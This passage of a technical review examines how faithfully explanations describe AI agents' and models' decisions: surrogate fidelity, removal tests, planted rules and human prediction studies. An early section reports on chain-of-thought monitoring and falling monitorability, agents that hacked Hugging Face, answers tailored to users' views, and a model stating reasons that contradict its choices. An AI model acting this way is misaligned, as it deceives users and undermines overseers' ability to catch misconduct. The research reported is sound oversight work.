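If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. The result also held when the predictor read the model's chain of thought instead of an explanation written for users.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. This is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an observer lacks, but explanations from other models provided most of the benefit.

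Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors into making the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and gave as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve. Following that principle, it would have continued both times, so its choice must have depended on something else.

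Mayne and colleagues prefer this kind of test partly because newer models are less easily swayed by planted cues, which leaves fewer changed answers to examine. Some cues still sway models, though, and those tested by Gema and colleagues followed the user's views in 43% to 58% of cases. Good predictions also don't prove that an explanation gives the right reason, as with the Fixed agent on the search-and-rescue mission. The test cases were choices between two options, which are much simpler than an agent's run of thirty steps.

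Stated reasoning can also help people catch an agent doing something it shouldn't, even if the text is incomplete, as long as it includes enough to reveal the misbehavior. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite this as evidence that monitoring is valuable, and warn that it depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

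The benefit of seeing a model's reasoning varies with the task. Gema and colleagues asked another model, the monitor, to detect answers tailored to the user's views. It ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Access to the reasoning raised this rate by only one or two percentage points when the information about the user's views came from the user, and had no detectable effect when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor gained two to three points in both cases.

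Recent models may give investigators less written reasoning to examine. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remains legible. When an agent doesn't write down its reasons, an investigator has only the rest of the trace and any evidence from further runs.

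## Which kinds of decision model have these methods been tested on?

Researchers often present these methods as suitable for any decision model, but they have tested each on only a few. One successful run shows that a method can produce explanations for a model's decisions, but not that its explanations are about equally faithful across different kinds of model, such as planners and neural networks. To show that, researchers have to score the method's faithfulness on several kinds of model, and they have rarely done so.

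Some studies cover several agents. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) applied one method to agents that play chess, Go and Atari games. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) trained surrogates for agents produced by three different training algorithms. It builds on an earlier method called SILVER with RL-guided labelling (RL is reinforcement learning).

| Method | Intended range | Decision models tested | Input | Faithfulness checked? |
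|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah: policy descriptions | Robot controllers of any kind | Written rules, a tabular learner, a small neural network | Logged function calls, yes/no predicates | No, only agreement with an expert's summary |
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues: MIRIAM | Any type of autonomy, including deep learning | Neptune | Expert's commentary, mission data | No |
| Gavriilidis and colleagues: distilled tree | Any autonomy architecture | Neptune in simulation, then marine vehicles in a river | Sensor, mission and navigation data | Fidelity only, in later work |
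| Ehsan and colleagues: rationales | Agents whose states and actions fit in a string | Human players' moves in the perception studies | Game state and move | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: tree paths | Any policy, including deep networks | Hand-written policies in three simulated tasks | Named state features | Yes, against known intentions |
| Puri and colleagues: saliency maps | Any agent that gives a value for each action | A chess engine, a Go network, Atari networks | Board or image, action values | No, only agreement with chess experts |
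| SILVER with RL-guided labelling | Networks with image inputs and many actions | Networks from three training algorithms | 16 numbers computed from images | Fidelity only |
| Qian and colleagues: ReShap | As above | Networks from three training algorithms | 16 numbers from images, or 8 named features | Fidelity only |
| Vineis and colleagues: trace reports | Any agent with a sufficiently detailed log | Three language-model agents | Execution trace | Yes, against the log |

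Zhang and colleagues scored explanations of hand-written policies, although they had earlier presented their method as applicable to teams trained by reinforcement learning. This difference is easy to miss. In two of the three conditions for the rescue task, they told the language model that it was explaining a neural network, and they describe the policies they tested only by behaviour: an optimal one, one that explored every room first, and one that always went north.

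### Planners, teams and physical robots

Several methods, such as the one that forbids a robot's move and plans again, were designed for planners. Among the methods in the table, the clearest test on a system that searches ahead is the one by Puri and colleagues, who used the chess engine Stockfish. Their method removes a piece from the board, asks the engine for new values of the available moves, and measures how far the chosen move has lost ground to the others. If Q(s, a) is the value of move *a* in position *s*, the chosen move's share is

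P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all moves *b* that are legal both with and without the piece. Suppose that removing White's queen lowers the value of every White move by the same amount. The change cancels out of the fraction, P stays the same, and the queen gets a score of zero. Earlier methods highlighted the queen in such a position because they measured the change in value itself. The full score also falls if the removal changes how the other moves compare with one another.

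Skilled players solved 72% of a set of chess puzzles with these maps and 57% without them. Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. Both results show that the maps identify pieces that matter in chess, but not that they identify what mattered in Stockfish's search, because a map could match the experts and still leave out a piece that affected the engine's choice. For Go and the Atari games, Puri and colleagues give only examples, so readers can't compare how well the method works across the agents. The method also needs action values, which a vehicle that runs on written rules doesn't have.

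No reported test of the methods in the table uses a behaviour tree, a common type of robot program that arranges conditions and actions in a hierarchy, with alternatives for when an action fails. The closest case is Neptune, which switches between named behaviours.

Tests with several agents are more common, but the methods mostly explain one agent at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained separate trees for the medic and the engineer, and Farooq and Iqbal trained one for each simulated drone. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found in *Overcooked* that explaining even one agent may require information about its partner.

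Fewer tests have used physical robots. Robb and colleagues do not report checking MIRIAM's explanations in its sea-loch trials. A surface vehicle, the Sonobot, relayed messages in those trials, but it ran on a different control program and the operator had to use separate software for it. The researchers suggest putting Neptune on such vehicles, which would extend MIRIAM to another vehicle but not to another decision model. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues later describe MIRIAM as working with drones, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles, but this also extends it only to other vehicles.

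The river trial planned by Gavriilidis and colleagues offered a better opportunity to compare the method on two programs, because each vehicle would carry both Neptune and MOOS-IvP, a control program from MIT. But they later reported only one fidelity figure for the river, which isn't enough to tell whether their surrogate would copy both programs equally well.

### SILVER with RL-guided labelling

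The original SILVER method explained agents that choose between two actions using a few named features. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends it to the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has 9 possible actions, and *RoadRunner*, which has 18. The agents are neural networks. One training algorithm, DQN, teaches a network to estimate the value of each action, while PPO and A2C teach it to give each action a probability. The method has six steps:

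1. An image encoder reduces four successive game frames to 16 numbers, which serve as the features.
2. The agent plays 1,000 episodes. For each sampled state, the method calculates a Shapley value for every feature, which gives a list of 16 credits.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar lists, making as many clusters as there are actions.
4. For each pair of clusters, the method finds the recorded state whose list is most nearly the same distance from both centres. With *n* actions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so *Ms. Pac-Man* yields 36 of these boundary states and *RoadRunner* 153.
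5. The method queries the agent for its action in each boundary state. This is the RL-guided labelling. The original method inferred the action from the nearest clusters, which becomes ambiguous when several clusters are close.
6. It trains a surrogate on the boundary states and their actions. The surrogate is a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression, which calculates a probability for each action from a weighted sum of the features.

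Querying the agent ensures that the labels are right, but not that the states are well chosen. The clustering algorithm doesn't use the actions, so nine clusters needn't correspond to nine actions. A state halfway between two cluster centres may be far from any point where the agent would switch actions. Also, 36 examples are very few for describing how an agent plays *Ms. Pac-Man*.

### ReShap

Qian and colleagues' ReShap drops the clusters and boundary states. It records every state the agent visits and the action taken there, and trains the surrogate on all of them. It still calculates Shapley values to describe which features matter, but they don't affect the surrogate. The training is therefore ordinary distillation, without DAgger's extra queries in the states that the surrogate reaches by mistake.

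Qian and colleagues added *LunarLander*, a simulated spacecraft with eight named features, such as height and vertical speed, and four actions. They compared each surrogate's score in the game with the original agent's:

| Game | Training algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
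| *RoadRunner* | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| *RoadRunner* | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| *LunarLander* | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| *LunarLander* | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| *LunarLander* | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the numbers that label the actions as quantities. In *LunarLander*, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the left engine is fired in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the regression averages 1 and 3 and predicts 2, the main engine.

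The A2C agents are missing from the two Atari games because each took the same action in every recorded state (173,506 states in *Ms. Pac-Man* and 278,159 in *RoadRunner*). Any surrogate can copy such an agent perfectly. In the study of SILVER with RL-guided labelling, however, an A2C agent in *RoadRunner* chose at least five different actions, so a result for one A2C agent may not hold for another.

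Both papers chart fidelity for each algorithm, surrogate and game, and discuss four of the figures:

| Method | Game | Training algorithm | Surrogate | Fidelity | Surrogate's score against the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVER with RL-guided labelling | *Ms. Pac-Man* | PPO | Logistic regression | 82.9% | Much lower |
| SILVER with RL-guided labelling | *RoadRunner* | DQN | Decision tree | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
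| ReShap | *LunarLander* | DQN | Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| ReShap | *LunarLander* | DQN | Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

Qian and colleagues use the score as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one, which is suitable for evaluating a model that replaces the agent but not one that explains it.

Qian and colleagues also report fidelity and scores for the full trees but print trees cut to three levels, so they did not evaluate the trees that people can read. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, even the short tree explains little. In a language model's account of one path, the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. Nobody knows what these features represent. In *LunarLander*, one path tests vertical speed and rotation before firing the main engine, which makes sense as a way to slow a descent. ReShap can be applied to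 both agents, but it gives an operator a usable explanation only of the lander.

A study with 50 people tested whether they could follow a *Ms. Pac-Man* tree by having them work out which action it would choose, so it doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. The feature values in the questions seem to belong to the tree from the earlier method, because they run into the thousands and that tree has thresholds such as 14,173, while the first threshold in ReShap's tree is 0.81.

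All these agents are neural networks, so changing the training algorithm does not test the methods on a different kind of decision model.

### Signs of uneven performance

Existing results suggest that a method can explain some systems more faithfully than others. In the rescue task, the trees trained by Zhang and colleagues agreed with the engineer's policy in 83% of decisions under the Search strategy, 96% under Rescue and 100% under Fixed. All three policies were hand-written, so fidelity varied even within one kind of decision model.

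The reports by Vineis and colleagues matched the logs least closely for the TRAIL agent, and the length of the logs doesn't explain this. On logs of up to ten steps, the average score was 0.90 for the ReAct agent (five logs), 0.79 for the agent that plans, acts and reflects (eight logs), and 0.64 for TRAIL (eight logs). With so few logs, the difference between the first two agents could easily be due to chance.

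### A test across model classes

A proper test would use one task, one vocabulary and several kinds of decision model whose rules the researchers know. For example, the task could be to decide when an underwater vehicle surfaces, based on six yes/no conditions: a survey is about to start, forty minutes have passed since launch, the battery is low, the last position fix is old, the vehicle is in transit, and an obstacle is ahead. With only 64 possible states, the researchers could query every model in all of them and find out exactly which conditions its decisions depend on.

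The researchers would then build each of several rules into every kind of model. The rules might be to surface before a survey, to surface after forty minutes, and to surface when the battery is low and the fix is old. Written code and a behaviour tree can state such a rule directly. A planner can follow it if surfacing scores better than staying down in exactly the states where the rule requires surfacing. For a network, an engineer can set the weights by hand. A unit that adds 1 for a low battery and 1 for an old fix, and triggers the ascent when the total exceeds 1.5, requires both conditions. With a threshold of 0.5, either is enough. Because every kind of model follows every rule, a difficult rule can't make one kind look worse than the others.

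In this part of the test, a method that uses only states and actions should do equally well on every kind of model, because the policies are identical. The comparison is informative for methods that use other information as well, such as function calls, action values or an expert's commentary. The expert shouldn't know which model is running. If a method can't produce an explanation for one kind of model, the results should include that failure.

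Real networks don't have hand-set weights, so the researchers should also let each kind of model handle the task in its usual way, with a network that learns from rewards and a planner that weighs realistic costs. The policies will differ, but querying all 64 states still shows what each one depends on. If a method does worse on the trained network, the cause may be a complicated policy rather than the network itself. The researchers can check by copying the network's 64 decisions into a lookup table and having the method explain the table. If it scores just as low there, the policy is the cause.

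The missions used to build the explanations should include many in which the survey starts forty minutes after launch, and the test questions should include some about postponed surveys. Otherwise, a method that can't distinguish the effect of the survey from the effect of time since launch could still get a perfect score.

With 200 independently sampled explanations for each kind of model and a success rate near 80%, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, so a ten-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The researchers should publish separate scores for each kind of model and for claims about behaviour, dependence and process. A method that scores 95% on written rules, 95% on planners and 50% on networks averages 80%, which would mislead anyone who has to explain a network.

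## How is faithfulness measured?

The most common measure for a surrogate is fidelity, the share of test states in which it chooses the same action as the policy. For N test states,

fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)],

where π is the policy and π̂ is the surrogate. The term in the sum is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. Farooq and Iqbal calculated this for their simulated drones on 20,000 states that they had kept out of the trees' training. Testing on the training states would flatter a large tree, which can simply memorise them.

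Suppose an engineer samples 1,000 states from an underwater vehicle's missions, and 50 of them are emergencies. The policy cruises in all 950 ordinary states, and in every emergency it stops, turns away or surfaces. The surrogate matches the policy in every ordinary state and in 10 of the emergencies, but it cruises in the other 40.

| | All 1,000 states | 950 ordinary states | 50 emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
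| Surrogate | 96% | 100% | 20% |
| "Always cruise" | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The surrogate's score of 96% is less impressive when compared with the score of a rule that ignores the state and always cruises. An operator who asks why the vehicle suddenly stopped is asking about an emergency, and the surrogate chooses a different action from the vehicle in four out of five emergencies.

The formula also assumes that the policy always does the same thing in the same state. If a policy turns left or right at random with equal probability, even a surrogate that copies those probabilities exactly will match only about half of the policy's turns. It's better to compare such a policy's probabilities with the surrogate's.

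### The choice of test states

The surrogate's fidelity is 1 − 0.8q, where q is the share of test states that are emergencies. It is 100% with no emergencies, 96% in the engineer's sample, and 60% if half the test states are emergencies. Separate scores for ordinary states and emergencies do not depend on this share, but 50 emergencies are too few for a precise score, because the standard error of the 20% fidelity on emergencies is almost 6 percentage points.

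The system's own behaviour also affects which states arise. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, simulated 17 language-model agents on a circle. Each agent read a description of the others' positions and then moved forward, moved back or stayed. The researchers trained a separate surrogate for each of three ways of describing the positions. All three predicted the agents' choices well in new states that the researchers constructed, but only one had training data that adequately covered the states that arose when the agents reacted to one another.

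A language-model agent's behaviour can also depend on how a state is worded. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT the same histogram of positions with differently labelled bins, its action probabilities shifted by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the variation between repeated measurements. A surrogate tested with one wording may therefore poorly predict how the agent acts when given another.

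Fidelity counts every state equally, but success at a task may depend on only a few. If one missed emergency is enough to lose the vehicle, the surrogate with 96% fidelity will perform almost as badly as "always cruise". Conversely, if the policy passes every rock on the left and the surrogate passes every rock on the right, they disagree at every rock but may complete the same missions. The Atari surrogates in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* showed both kinds of mismatch between fidelity and performance.

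### What a high score can hide

In the emergency example, the surrogate misses most of what distinguishes the policy from a much simpler rule. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar problem with neural networks that predict a number instead of choosing an action. Eshbaugh trained linear surrogates g to copy each network f and measured the match as

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)).

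A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always giving the network's average prediction. One dataset contained people's medical insurance costs:

| Model | Match with the network | Match with the actual costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1 | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the costs | not reported | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.92 | 0.67 |

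The surrogate matches the network closely but predicts costs less well than an ordinary linear model. Its linear form can't be the whole reason, because the ordinary model is linear too.

In a test on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models only on middle-income areas. The surrogate matched the network equally well in those areas and in the richest ones, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. Despite this equal fidelity, the surrogate predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas, with a typical error of 0.72 against 0.52, but more accurately in the richest areas, with 0.84 against 0.93.

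These results count against using a surrogate to explain why a network performs well. If an operator wants to know what a vehicle's policy can do that a simple autopilot can't, a surrogate may not show it, because it may lose those abilities. The results don't make the surrogates unfaithful, since a surrogate is supposed to copy the network's mistakes as well.

Two models can also give the same outputs while relying on different inputs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how often this happens with language models. Their surrogates are open models that researchers study in place of closed ones such as GPT-4o, not distilled copies. They asked 11 models yes/no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds ℓ(x), which measure how strongly a model favours one answer. They then removed one sentence at a time and calculated its importance as

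Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i).

The median r² (squared correlation) between pairs of models was 0.718 for their answers, 0.451 for the importance of sentences, and 0.168 for the importance of single words.

The gap between answers and sentences is partly due to how the comparison works. If two models both answer correctly, their log-odds will be high on questions with one true answer and low on questions with the other, which raises the correlation. Among questions whose true answer was yes, the median correlations were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for sentences. Among those that both models also answered correctly, the order reversed, to 0.214 and 0.559. So the study shows that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons, but not that models generally agree less on reasons than on answers.

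Such a stand-in can still be useful for some questions. The open model Qwen 2.5-14B identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time in the third of cases where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time in the rest. Guessing would have been right 29% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the cases where it was reliable.

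Engineers can apply the same idea to a distilled surrogate by changing one condition in a state and checking whether the policy's action and the surrogate's action both change. A surrogate that agrees with the policy in every possible state will always pass, but one that agrees only in the logged states can fail, because the changed state may not be in the logs. For instance, if a surrogate of the clock-driven network surfaces before surveys, it will fail the test when somebody postpones a survey.

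Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, deals with the weakness that the "always cruise" rule exposes by measuring a surrogate's improvement over a simple reference. Let D(g, f) be the average squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the model's, and D(r, f) the same for the reference r. Then

skill = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f).

A perfect copy scores 1, a copy no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. If we count mismatched actions instead of squared differences, the vehicle's surrogate has 40 and "always cruise" has 50, so the surrogate's skill is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2. This score is much more informative than the 96% figure because it shows that the surrogate makes only 20% fewer mismatches than "always cruise".

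Burger tested surrogates that, like LIME's, describe a model near a single case. The model separated two crescent-shaped groups of points, and the cases were 50 points where it was almost undecided. Mean skill, with the model's average output as the reference, was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the point. Just 4.3% of the test samples fell that close, so they hardly affected the overall score, and anyone who reports only that score would miss the difference. LIME might do better near the point because it gives closer samples more weight when fitting a surrogate, which Burger did not do.

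The samples can also be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of census records, and about 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss was negative. If a person has no gain or loss, independent noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of samples. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help. Drawing samples from similar real records produced no violations.

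In another experiment on 250 census records, Burger changed how the samples combined the features. Shuffling each feature separately changed the surrogate's top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8.0% when only a new sample was drawn. The squared disagreement with the model was almost the same with shuffling (0.0066) as without it (0.0064). Two explanations can therefore have practically equal fidelity but identify different features, as with the two trees for the underwater vehicle.

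### Changing the inputs an explanation names

Fidelity is one of many measures. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups. When an explanation claims that a decision depends on certain inputs, the most direct test is to change those inputs and see whether the decision changes.

Shanklin and colleagues compare three established measures of this kind. Let s(x) be how strongly the model supports its decision in state x. Two of the measures are

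comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named inputs),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named inputs).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because the decision changes when the named inputs are removed, and low sufficiency, because those inputs alone are enough to produce it. The vehicle in the earlier example surfaces only if its battery is low and its last position fix is old. An explanation that names only the battery would score 1 on both measures. Comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible score, because the low battery was necessary for the ascent, and the vehicle stays down if we charge it. But the vehicle also stays down if we keep the battery low and make the fix recent, so the low battery was not enough on its own and sufficiency is 1, the worst possible score.

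The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each input a credit. The sum of the changed inputs' credits predicts how much the model's support will fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction over many changes. Shapley values give the low battery and the old fix a credit of 0.5 each. When only the battery changes, the predicted fall is 0.5 but the real fall is 1, so the squared error is 0.25. Changing only the fix gives the same error and changing both gives none, so infidelity is about 0.17 if the three changes count equally.

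The vehicle that surfaces if *either* condition holds gets the same equal credits. Changing one condition alone has no effect on it, so the squared error is again 0.25 and the infidelity about 0.17. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, so evaluators have to choose the measure that fits the claim in the explanation.

The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the removed input. With image classifiers, researchers often replace the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly support for the answer falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 explanation methods this way on over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods depended on whether zeros, average values, noise or something else replaced the pixels.

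Even in a linear model, which input seems most important can depend on how the inputs are changed. Suppose the output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. Replacing a with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing b with zero lowers it by 10, so b seems more important. But if we add the same amount of noise to either input, the output changes three times as much for a. Replacing an input with zero measures how much it contributes now, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to it.

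A reverse version of the test starts with every pixel replaced and restores the most important pixels first. Its rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the score came from images very unlike those the classifier normally handles. The test may therefore mostly measure how the classifier responds to meaningless images, in which case its stability is not an advantage.

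*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) offers a better way to change the input to an agent in a game or simulator. It treats a map of important pixels as a source of hypotheses and tests them by changing the state of the game instead of the image, so the game draws a normal picture of the new situation. Similarly, a simulator that postpones a survey can update everything else that would change with it, so the vehicle never receives an impossible combination of readings.

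Some tests measure changes in an agent's performance rather than in its choices. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly disturb the features or states that an explanation calls critical and check how far the agent's performance falls. A large fall shows that those states matter for success, but not why the agent acted as it did in them. For example, random steering beside a reef would wreck the vehicle whatever its reasons for turning.

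### Planting a known rule

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks strange, a person can't tell whether the explanation is wrong or the model has a strange reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose reasons they know. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) provides a collection of such models, each with a known internal mechanism and a matching dataset, so researchers know what credits a good method should give. The models cover cases such as inputs that interact or cancel each other out.

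Training a model on data that follow a known rule is less reliable, because the model may learn something else. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the right answer in the data from those that influence the model. A faithful explanation must report the features that influence the model, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure by Bastings and colleagues that checks what the model has learned. They insert a telltale word into the training texts, confirm that the trained model uses it, and only then check whether an explanation ranks the word near the top.

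In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules on a much larger scale. They trained 720 small language models to make yes/no decisions about cars, films and safety policies, each from ten named fields. Every model learned a different decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some models also learned to explain their decisions by the true rule, others learned to give a false rule that used none of the right fields, and the rest had no training in explanation.

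Zhong and colleagues gave ten of a model's decisions, with or without its explanations of them, to a stronger language model, which wrote down the rule the first model appeared to follow. Another language model used that rule to predict 90 further decisions. The researchers also scored the rule on whether it named the right fields, using F1, which falls if the rule omits a right field or adds a wrong one.

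| Model's training in explanation | Correct predictions, without and with explanations | Right fields (F1), without and with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| True rule | 73.0% → 81.8% | 60.1% → 80.5% |
| None | 75.0% → 76.4% | 61.6% → 65.7% |
| False rule | 75.0% → 73.1% | 64.2% → 56.2% |

The false explanations named no relevant field but lowered prediction accuracy by only about two points, which is within the margin of error. The predictor also had ten real decisions to learn from, which reduced the effect of the false explanations. The score for naming the right fields fell by eight points. A test that measured only predictions could therefore have missed that the explanations were completely false, but the planted rule made this easy to check.

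The planted rules were simple and used clearly labelled fields, so a method that finds them may still fail on a robot that acts on camera images. Zhong and colleagues also don't claim that their models contain anything like a decision tree. Training determined which decisions the models made, but not how they computed them. A rule planted through training can therefore test claims about behaviour and dependence, but it can test claims about process only if the researchers also built the mechanism, for instance by writing the code.

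### Asking people to predict

A good explanation should help people predict what the system will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two ways to test this. In a forward test, people predict the model's output for a new input. In a counterfactual test, they predict its output after a change to the input, which comes closer to testing a claim that the output depends on a particular part of the input. The test cases have to be different from the explained cases, or an explanation can reveal the answer.

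It also helps to ask people for a prediction both before and after they see the explanation, because they may be able to guess the answer without it. Zhang and colleagues did this with their search-and-rescue agents. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that researchers can ask people to predict an agent's overall goal, provided that the explanation doesn't state it. Intermediate goals are harder to use, because there is no known objective way to establish what they are.

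In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether 100 people could identify agents' goals in *Ms. Pac-Man*. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw an explanation of one agent's decision and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

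| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Description of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Map of the parts of the image that mattered | 22.5% |

The maps came from Puri and colleagues' method, which had helped people solve chess puzzles. The low score doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful, because a map can correctly mark a nearby ghost as the reason for a turn without showing whether the agent's goal is to eat the ghost, escape from it or die.

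Some of the successes are also less impressive than they look. When shown expected rewards, participants recognised the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but it was the only agent with negative rewards, so they only had to notice the minus sign. How well participants thought they understood an explanation was unrelated to their accuracy, and when the explanation described the next action, those who were more confident were right less often.

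Language models are cheaper than human participants, but they can sometimes predict a classifier's outputs without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a classifier would label texts such as film reviews. The classifier was wrong in half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model scored over 70% with no explanation or examples, and adding explanations then improved its score little. To score over 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts misled both.

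Hiding the names of the labels prevents this shortcut but creates another. When the labels were "Class_1" and "Class_2", an explanation that only revealed what each label stood for beat all the real methods, although it contained nothing about how the classifier made decisions. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a comparison and testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong. A simple rule can't predict those cases, just as it can't predict the vehicle's emergencies.

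| Test | Access needed | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Same-action fidelity on logged states | Logged states and actions, and the surrogate | Behaviour, in situations like those in the log |
| Same-action fidelity on chosen states | Queries to the policy, and the surrogate | Behaviour, in the kinds of state tested |
| Skill against a simple rule | As for fidelity, plus the simple rule | Behaviour beyond what the simple rule predicts |
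| Changing the named inputs | Queries to the policy, or a simulator that runs it | Dependence on those inputs, for the changes made |
| Disturbing "critical" states | A simulator that runs the policy | Importance of those states for performance |
| Planted rule in a trained model | Control over training, and a check that the model uses the rule | The method's ability to find dependence of that kind |
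| Known mechanism in a built model | Control over the code or the network's weights | The method's ability to describe that process |
| Predicting the next action | Recorded actions, and people or a language model | Behaviour, as far as readers can learn it from the explanation |
| Predicting the output after a change | Queries to the policy, and people or a language model | Dependence, as far as readers can learn it from the explanation |
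| Identifying the goal | Agents trained on known rewards, and people | Usefulness for recognising what an agent was trained to do |

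## When does expert narration stay faithful to the decision process?

Engineers can test an expert's commentary much as they test a surrogate, by turning it into predictions and comparing them with what the system does. How well it is likely to do depends on where the expert's reasons come from. There are three possibilities:

- An *actor* explains their own action, as the *Frogger* players did.
- An *insider* explains a system whose rules they know, perhaps because they wrote them.
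- An *onlooker* sees only what a system does and infers the reasons.

Only an actor could draw on introspection, which is direct awareness of one's own thinking. An insider can explain a decision correctly by remembering the rules, and an onlooker can do so by inferring well. The same person can be an insider about one decision and an onlooker about another. An engineer who wrote a vehicle's navigation rules knows why it turned at a waypoint, but has to guess why it swerved if another company supplied the neural network that avoids obstacles. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had MIRIAM's expert explain videos of missions, so the expert was an onlooker wherever they didn't already know Neptune's rules.

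Actors lose that advantage when somebody uses their words to explain a machine, as Omeiza and colleagues did with the driving instructor's commentary.

### Can people report their own reasons?

Psychologists dispute how much even the person making a decision knows about how they made it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied that it had mattered.

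They also describe a study by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job application and judged the applicant. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and measured how much each detail changed the average judgement. The women then said how much each detail had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the application predicted how such details would influence a judgement.

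| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Whether or not the readers were right, they agreed closely with people who had made no judgement. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences what. Each correlation covers only five details, so the readers may have been somewhat accurate despite the low figures. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that, for their own experiments, they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong.

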